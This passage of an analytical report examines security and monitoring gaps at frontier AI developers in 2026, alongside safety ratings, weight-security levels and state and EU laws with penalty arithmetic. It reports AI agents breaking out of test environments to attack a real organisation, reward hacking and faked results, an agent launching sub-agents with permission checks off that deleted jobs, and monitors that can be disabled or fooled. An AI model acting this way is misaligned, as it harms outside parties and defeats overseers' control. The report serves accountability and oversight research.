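Anthropic writes of the April effort that "what this work missed was evaluations," especially those that outside companies ran. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but it generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Casar's letter dates the research model's incident to June, so at least one model attacked a real organisation after the effort had begun.

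The April work covered Anthropic's weights, clusters and customer data, but left a gap in tests that could mainly hurt other people. This is consistent with the idea that companies protect themselves before they protect strangers. The gap may also have an innocent explanation, since security teams start with the systems that hold the most valuable things, and a test range full of fictional companies looks harmless. Anthropic says it now has to change how it models such threats.

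By spring 2026, Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Some rewarded models for cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, and others were broken or misconfigured. In a fraction of training runs, Anthropic had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which it tries to avoid because doing so may teach a model to hide its reasoning.

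In April, the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfigurations. Anthropic gives no separate figure for reward hacking. It put the flagged environments back only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

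To see what unfiltered training might do, researchers trained a version of Claude Opus on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face breach, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while none of Anthropic's eight ordinary models did. If that result carries over to real conditions, checking environments is a security measure, and the rush to produce more of them made the models more dangerous. Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model predicts this kind of rush when employers can count new environments more easily than judge whether each one is sound.

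### Contractors with too much access

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to it. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and had offered it to about 40 organisations to help them strengthen their defences. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Bloomberg broke the story, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) retells it in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

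According to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. His argument would apply to any limited release, but these users reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors.

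Anthropic's August 2026 risk report probably describes the same event. Contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key that let them use several models. They had access to Mythos for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the model weights or customer data.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a second lapse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping make biological weapons were off for contractors who gave feedback on the models. Only the contracting companies had vetted these people, who numbered about 50,000. The setting that turned the classifiers off also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged, so the company had no alerts to review. It later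 checked stored transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

In a third lapse, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's use nor the agents, and staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks the agent deleted other jobs by mistake but has no record to confirm this. Externalities cannot explain this gap in monitoring, since the lapse harmed only Anthropic.

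### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was originally stricter than its rivals' frameworks. It set capability levels in advance, specified the protection each required, and committed the company to pause development or delay release if that protection was not ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

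Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those against the misuse of its models for biological weapons and the theft of weights by criminals. But it turned its commitment to protect more capable models against most government hackers into a recommendation for the whole industry. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors can make such a case and its own protection is weaker than theirs. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to grade itself on a list of safety goals, though it can change the goals.

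Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argues in the policy that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Slashdot quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company could not meet the highest security standards alone.

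Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause. They were critical at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they note that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. METR reviewed part of the first risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

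Other critics thought trust in Anthropic was gone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, but gave it credit for saying so openly. Oliver Habryka, quoted there, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Since its second version, however, the policy had let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival went ahead without any. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how favourable the political climate would be, and that the new commitments offered more transparency that outsiders could verify.

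An earlier change drew less attention: in May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its current security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision. Relaxing a rule just as it takes effect gives outsiders some reason to doubt the company's next rule, even if the original was unrealistic.

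The revision is unusually direct evidence of race pressure, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason for it. But it does not explain the open test environments, since the January incident happened while the old promise was still in force. The old version of the policy also listed cyber operations only as something to assess, and version 3.0 removed them, so the policy gave staff no particular reason to secure tests of hacking skills. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

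Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some work in 2026 when its own systems had problems. It froze changes to its training environments two months after dropping the promise and suspended some training in August. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but outsiders cannot rely on discretionary pauses when making plans.

### Mistakes and choices

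The open internet connection looks like a mistake. Anthropic and Irregular each seem to have relied on the other, no published evidence shows that anyone had warned them, and Anthropic halted the tests within a day of looking. The contractors' missing filters also look like a mistake, since nobody would deliberately design a setting that hid its own effects. Both errors lasted for months because nobody checked, and checking takes staff time away from other work.

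Anthropic chose to check a quarter of its coding agents' consequential actions and one in 500 of most others, presumably to limit computing costs. It also chose to produce training environments faster than it could vet them. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

Anthropic's stated priority on safety seems to have led it to start on security earlier and made it willing to search its own records, but its tests were still not secure. OpenAI, which critics accuse of caring less about safety, left the same kind of work unmonitored. The two companies could share this gap because they face the same commercial pressure, or because the whole field had assumed that tests were safe. The planning documents for Anthropic's April effort could help decide between these explanations. If somebody proposed including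 evaluations and a manager refused because of the cost or the schedule, commercial pressure was to blame. If nobody raised it, Anthropic had a blind spot that a bigger security budget alone might not have removed.

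## How common the gaps are, according to surveys and ratings

Most of the known gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic came to light through an incident or the company's search of its own records. A developer that has had no visible incident and has never searched its records may have the same gaps. Surveys and ratings should give a fairer picture because they cover companies whether or not something has gone wrong, but most rely on what companies choose to publish.

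### Monitoring at four frontier developers

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any person's knowledge or permission. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not one that could survive a serious effort to shut it down.

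METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that it varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. These findings describe how well the monitors worked rather than how much they covered.

Figures on monitoring coverage exist for two of the four companies. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026 and estimated that the monitors could have checked only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic that GPT-5.5 and stronger models produced inside the company, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The estimate covers the period up to 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI was already expanding the system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot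 review*. Anthropic's own figures are much lower, at a quarter of the consequential actions of common coding agents and 0.2% of most other traffic with tools, but they count what a monitor actually checked, while the OpenAI figures count what one could have checked.

Monitoring coverage can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. OpenAI disclosed in July that it had raised the share of its computing power used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold within six months, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. If agent traffic grew by the same factor, an unchanged monitoring budget would have covered a hundredth of the share it covered before.

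METR also collected 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for example by breaking out of test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents came from public documents, private reports by the companies and METR's own tests. They cannot be turned into a rate without the total number of agent runs, and a company that looks harder for misbehaviour will contribute more of them.

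METR acknowledges limits to its report. Any of the four companies could have left the project without the public knowing. Each could remove or disguise unpublished information about itself, and METR noted a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it did this because its work depends on good relations with them. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for evaluations, but developers give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

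Nearly all of this would make the report more favorable to the companies than the facts justify. The four developers were also willing to let an outsider in, and xAI and the Chinese developers have not shown that they are. If the gaps are common among these four, they are probably at least as common elsewhere.

At a briefing in September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, made the broader claim that models inside AI companies often "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and run without internal safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan has just written a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic cofounder, so he may know more than he can say. But the examples at the briefing were the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so his remarks add little evidence about other companies.

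### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, who the institute says volunteered their time, graded the companies in the areas they knew. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

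Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral got failing grades.

Only one of the 37 indicators deals directly with monitoring of internal use. On that indicator, the institute found no public plan at five companies: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. Google DeepMind's framework calls for safeguards such as chain-of-thought monitoring only if a risk assessment finds that internal use would be unacceptably dangerous without them.

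However, the lack of a plan is poor evidence that a company doesn't monitor its systems. Z.ai told the institute that it keeps records of all internal use for at least 30 days and analyses every interaction for abnormal activity. If that is true, Z.ai checks a larger share of its internal traffic than Anthropic did. Yet Z.ai got an F for the area that includes monitoring, while Anthropic got a D+. The institute could not verify what any company told it.

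A published plan can also mislead graders. OpenAI had described a monitoring system that covered all its standard internal coding agents, and the institute recorded it. About five weeks after the institute's evidence cutoff, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that the system did not cover. Nothing in OpenAI's description was false, but a grader relying on it could not have seen the gap.

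In the survey, OpenAI acknowledged that outside safety tests of its latest flagship model had finished only after many teams inside the company were using it. METR had warned against this order of events in January 2025.

The index is more reliable when it relies on documents that anyone can compare. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. In the first version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" until it had the right protection. The second version called a pause one possible response, and the third left it out. Meta replaced an instruction to stop development at its highest risk level with permission to continue if it took precautions. Anthropic's retreat in February 2026 was therefore typical of the leading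 companies. Several of the new versions make a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do, which suggests that race pressure is at least part of the reason.

The graders are not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members are prominent for their worries about advanced AI. A stricter panel would probably lower every grade without changing the order much. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their model weights, even though their customers can add whatever controls they need. That objection is reasonable for safeguards around a product, but it does not cover Mistral's own sandboxes and logs, which customers cannot add.

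The institute concedes that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It could not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, for example, because they rarely disclose it.

### How well companies guard their model weights

Most people rate the security of model weights on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, each named for the attackers it should stop. It also identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could carry out each one, according to Irregular's summary of the same name. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the paper, and the company later built the test environments from which Anthropic's models reached the internet.

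Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 2 stops opportunistic attacks such as ransomware and mass phishing. Level 3 should stop organised criminals and disloyal employees. A company at level 4 can withstand most attacks by states that are only moderately capable or only moderately interested in it. Level 5 is for a company that a leading cyber power has made a top priority. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify what level 5 would require, aims only to make attacks by such a power "plausibly" fail.

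The most recent estimate, in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier developers at roughly level 3. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*) that most were between levels 2 and 3. If both are right, the companies have gained at most one level in two years, while their models have become far more valuable to steal.

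These are informed guesses. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker prefaced an estimate by saying that companies' levels are "not publicly stated anywhere". Google DeepMind comes closest to an exception, since it says it has reached level 2. The post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes that claim as credible but level 2 as insufficient for the dangers of current models. It calls xAI's claim to be safe from any motivated attacker short of a state "very implausible".

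Even careful companies may not reach Level 3, because it includes protection against insiders. Anthropic narrowed its own standard in May 2025 so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The levels also cover only the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) provides a separate scale for research methods and lists 44 ways to steal them. Methods are scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief can sometimes get one from a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company could secure its weights and still have the problem that OpenAI's staff described with its shared code repository.

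Ladish argued that companies would reach level 3, and some perhaps level 4, out of self-interest because weights are valuable property, but that they would not reach level 5. He guessed that level 5 would cost about a third of a company's budget, which would deter almost any company. As an invented example, suppose a company spends $30 billion a year, so level 5 costs $10 billion, and a theft would cost it $20 billion. Level 5 would pay for itself only if it cut the yearly chance of a theft by at least 50 percentage points. If a theft would also do $80 billion of harm to the public, a cut of 10 points would justify the expense for society.

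The weakest part of this argument is the figure of a third, which Ladish offered as a rough guess in 2024. Most of a developer's budget now goes to chips, so if the cost of guards, hardware and security engineers has grown more slowly than the cost of chips, security's share will have fallen. An estimate of roughly level 3 in 2026 fits his prediction, but a shortage of engineers who know how to build anything better could also explain it.

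### Staff, money, computing power and papers

No frontier developer is known to publish the share of its staff, spending or computing power that goes to security and monitoring. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a centre that works on the immediate safety of its products.

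Other staffing figures come from scattered remarks. Ladish said that Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff for most of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each temporarily put well over 100 people on security work in 2026, but neither said how many people normally do it.

The best-known figure for computing power is OpenAI's pledge of 20% for safety research, which people who knew the team say it did not keep. Because the pledge was for research, a company could keep one like it in full and still leave its evaluations unmonitored.

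Companies disclose their donations more readily than their internal spending. The institute's evidence on OpenAI lists $7.5 million for a fund for independent alignment research. OpenAI also told the institute that the company's charitable foundation would invest at least $1 billion within a year in health and in making society more resilient to AI. Donations earn public credit that a team reading alerts does not, so this difference in disclosure is what one would expect if companies respond to what outsiders can see.

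The institute counted papers published from 2023 to May 2026 that could help avert large-scale risks. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used an OpenAI model to sort 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of the 2,540 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, 383 (15%) were about safety and reliability, compared with about 12% of the universities' papers.

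Companies do not neglect safety in their publications compared with academics, but Strauss and colleagues found that company research concentrates on adjusting and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. Research on making a model follow instructions helps sell the model as well as make it safe. Neither finding measures protective infrastructure, because an engineer who closes a hole in a sandbox rarely writes a paper about it.

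### Younger companies and companies that adopt AI

Smaller companies have also left out protection that is far cheaper than a reasoning monitor. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that made the company famous within days. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, examined DeepSeek's public systems and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. Wiz also reported that an intruder could have taken full control of the database. Wiz's cofounder Ami Luttwak told Reuters that DeepSeek closed it less than an hour after Wiz alerted the company.

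A password costs almost nothing, and DeepSeek could have added one without delaying a launch, so an honest mistake is more likely than a decision to save money. But someone has to look for such mistakes, and evidently nobody at DeepSeek checked its public systems as thoroughly as an outsider did in a few minutes. The company said nothing publicly at the time that would show whether it had ever assigned anyone to do this.

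In November 2025 Wiz published a study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Its researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub for passwords and access keys that the companies or their staff had published by mistake. They also searched deleted copies of code and employees' personal projects, and tested whether the keys were real. About 65% of the companies had leaked at least one. The companies with leaks were together worth more than $400 billion, so they included some large companies.

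When Wiz tried to warn the companies whose keys had leaked, nearly half of its messages failed to reach them or got no answer. This is more direct evidence of underinvestment than the leaks themselves, since any programmer can paste a key into the wrong file, while a working address for such warnings is a basic part of incident response. Wiz did not report how many of the keys would have let an intruder do serious damage, and companies with more programmers have more chances to leak one.

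Companies that only use AI have a different problem, since they are not racing to release a model. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. Of all the breached organisations, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one.

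The 97% figure comes from about 78 organisations and has no comparison group, so it doesn't prove that missing controls cause breaches. If 97% of organisations with no AI breach also lacked these controls, the figure would be no evidence that the controls help. The 63% figure is a better measure of how common the gap is, but it covers only organisations that had already been breached, which may be more careless than average. In many offices, staff probably began using chatbots before anyone was responsible for writing rules, so slow administration could explain much of the gap.

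Both publishers profit from concern about AI security. IBM sells tools for securing and governing AI, and Wiz sells software that finds exposed databases and leaked keys. By the time of the Forbes study, Google, which competes with many of the companies on the list, had also agreed to buy Wiz. The findings can still be true, since whether a leaked key works is a matter of fact, but both publishers have a reason to lead with their most frightening percentage.

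| Study | Who was examined | Method | Main figure or finding | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Tests of internal models and unpublished company information | Small rogue deployments plausible; monitoring of variable quality | Donors; developers supply access and free use of models |
| METR and Redwood Research, summer 2026, reported by CNA | OpenAI | Work inside the company | 75–94% of stronger models' agent traffic eligible for monitoring | Two nonprofits, which each sent a researcher |
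| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine developers | Public documents, survey, seven graders | Best grade C+; no public plan for internal monitoring at five | The institute; graders volunteered |
| Strauss and colleagues, 2025 | Five companies, six universities | Papers sorted by an AI model | 15% of company papers on safety and reliability | Three foundations |
| Wiz, November 2025 | Forbes AI 50 | Search for working keys on GitHub | About 65% had leaked at least one | Wiz, which sells security |
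| IBM, 2025 | 600 breached organisations | Research by the Ponemon Institute | 63% without a finished AI policy | IBM, which sells security |

### How to measure the incentive itself

The six studies in the table describe how much protection companies had, or said they had, at a particular time, but not why. A test might have gone unmonitored because a manager was protecting a launch date, an engineer forgot a setting, or a committee correctly judged the risk too small to bother with, and it would look the same in every study.

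Comparing companies does not isolate the effect of pressure. Anthropic scores higher than xAI, but the two differ in their leaders, staff, customers and the age of their systems, so nobody can say how much of the difference in scores comes from the pressure each is under. To do that, a researcher would have to watch the same company as pressure rises and the danger stays the same.

Surprise releases by rivals offer a way to do this. If a developer plans to launch a model in six weeks and a competitor unexpectedly releases one today, the developer has a stronger reason to hurry, but its own model is no safer. A researcher with access to the developer's planning software could compare launches that followed such a surprise with launches that did not.

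The comparison needs two kinds of task. Let *P* be the share of planned protection tasks, such as isolating a sandbox or connecting a monitor, that staff finish before the launch, and let *F* be the same share for product features. With 1 for launches after a surprise and 0 for the others, the effect of pressure on protection is

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) − (*F*₁ − *F*₀).

In a hypothetical case, staff normally finish 80% of protection tasks and 80% of features. After a surprise, they finish 60% of the protection tasks and 85% of the features. The effect is −20 − 5 = −25 percentage points, which would mean that managers took time from protection and gave some of it to features. If both shares fell to 60%, the effect would be zero, because the company would have been rushed but would not have cut protection more than features.

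It would help to separate the explanations if a researcher compared tasks that mainly protect the company, such as access controls on weights, with tasks that mainly protect strangers, such as isolating a hacking test. If only the tasks that protect strangers are neglected, externalities are the most likely cause. If both kinds are neglected equally, race pressure or rewards for visible work explain it better, and the researcher could then check whether the neglect is worse in teams whose bonuses depend on the launch date.

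The study could detect an effect as large as 25 points with about 90 tasks in each of the four groups if the tasks were independent. But one tight deadline delays many tasks at once, so they are not independent. If ten tasks from one launch carry about as much information as three or four independent ones, the study would need roughly 25 launches of each kind. A single developer would take years to complete that many, so several would have to take part.

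Companies could make the share of planned security work they finish look better by planning less of it, so the researcher should get the list of tasks before work on a model begins and have an outside engineer judge whether anything obvious is missing. A rival's release might also reveal a new danger and prompt more security work, which would hide some of the effect of pressure. The developers that agreed to take part would probably be the careful ones, as with METR's report, so the effect across the industry could be larger.

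A cheaper version could start with the years of dated tickets that developers already have, which show what staff planned, what they postponed and who approved the delay. Nobody wrote those tickets knowing that a researcher would read them. An embedded assessor with access to them could match postponed security and monitoring tasks to rivals' release dates without waiting for new launches.

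## Laws that require safety plans, incident reports and audits

A legislature can order developers to monitor their models, or it can let each developer write its own safety plan and fine those that break their plans. California, New York and Illinois have chosen the second approach. The European Union also asks for plans, but adds a general duty to keep models secure.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, created the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Because coverage depends on computing power, the law also applies to models that a developer never releases. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

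A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased model weights, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it manages the risk that such a model will evade oversight. About every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage.

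These are the right subjects, but SB 53 sets no minimum for any of them. It does not require a sandbox, a log or a person on call. Its operative provisions mention a developer's monitoring only in the definition of an incident, as something a model might subvert. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what the framework promises, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise little. The developer can also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

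Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, but the law doesn't provide for inspections. An earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped the audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

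### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes most of its definitions and duties from SB 53 and comes into force on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by large developers, will receive the reports. The office can write rules and may consider asking for more, such as information after an incident, so New York could tighten reporting without passing another law. The final act does not require outside audits, though earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

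The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a framework from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, assesses the developer's internal controls and reports any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

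The audit tests compliance, so its value depends on what the developer has promised. An auditor at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach could have reported the unmonitored evaluations as a violation only if the company had promised to monitor them. A good auditor might still have raised the lack of monitoring when assessing internal controls, but good auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

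### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring protection directly. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for providers. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

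A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code has to show that it complies in some other way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets the Code's passage on risk thresholds beside the one in California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines its thresholds, whereas the Code requires measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

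Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to specify which attackers, including insiders, they intend to stop and to adopt measures that can stop them. The listed measures include limits on who can access the model's weights, security monitoring, incident response, and sandboxes to keep a model from copying itself elsewhere. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim. Most of the listed measures guard against theft of the model, and far fewer address harm the model could do to the public. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

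The Act's duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine providers of these models until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether it applies to a model that the developer never intends to sell.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
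|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models above about 10²⁵ operations |
| Must publish or submit | Framework, model reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus registration | Same, plus registration and audit report | Framework and model reports to the AI Office, under the Code |
| Must have | What its framework promises | What its framework promises | What its framework promises | Adequate cybersecurity; reduction of systemic risks |
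| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who checks | Office of Emergency Services, attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services, attorney general | Private auditor, emergency agency, attorney general | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
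| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025; fines August 2026 |

### Federal access before release

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up what Latham & Watkins calls a voluntary government review of new frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), developers may give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

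The government has also intervened directly in model releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls the result a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot tell what tests a model has to pass.

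This access lets officials examine what a model can do shortly before its public release, but they cannot use it to examine the developer's logs, sandboxes or on-call staff. Thirty days before release is also late for a review, since employees may have used the model for months by then. The research model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face would never have been reviewed this way, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Limiting the release of GPT-5.6 also did not make OpenAI's own tests safer.

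### How large a fine would have to be

The invented company that skips its monitoring would be $36 million worse off if it built the system. Suppose that going without monitoring breaks the law, that the fine is *F*, and that the company puts the chance of being caught and fined at *q*. It builds the monitoring only if

*q* × *F* ≥ $36 million.

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is far too small to make the monitoring worth building, even if *q* is 1. A company that had already broken all three state laws and broke each one again would pay at most $7 million. The first version of New York's RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to an article on JD Supra. A company that expected to pay both penalties if caught would build the monitoring if it thought the chance of being caught was at least 90%.

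If the company has a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum European fine is $1.5 billion, and a 2.4% chance of paying it is enough. But a regulator may not impose the maximum, and it may not investigate until something goes wrong. In the example, an unmonitored launch leads to a serious incident one time in ten. If the Commission investigated only after incidents, it would have to impose the maximum fine after 24% of them to reach that 2.4% chance. A fine a tenth as large would not be enough even if it followed every incident.

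All this holds only if a missing monitor is illegal. The state laws make it illegal only if the company promised to have one, so a company with a vague framework risks no fine for lacking one. The Commission could argue that monitoring is part of reducing systemic risk, but a company could dispute that.

### What the sum leaves out

Delay can cost more than a fine. The invented company loses $20 million for each week it waits, so an order to stop selling a model for two weeks would cost it $40 million. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act provide only for financial penalties, whereas the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the European market. The American government's use of export controls made Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days. A similar withdrawal would cost the invented company about $54 million, enough to change its decision if it thought skipping the monitoring made a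 withdrawal 66 percentage points more likely. The company can't estimate how much skipping the monitoring would raise that likelihood, because the administration has not published its tests.

The laws also bind the company's rivals. The invented company would build the monitoring without any fine if it were confident that its main rival would do the same. A legal minimum for all companies could therefore work with modest penalties, provided they believed their rivals were complying. A law that only requires each company to follow its own plan does not have this effect, because the rival may have promised less.

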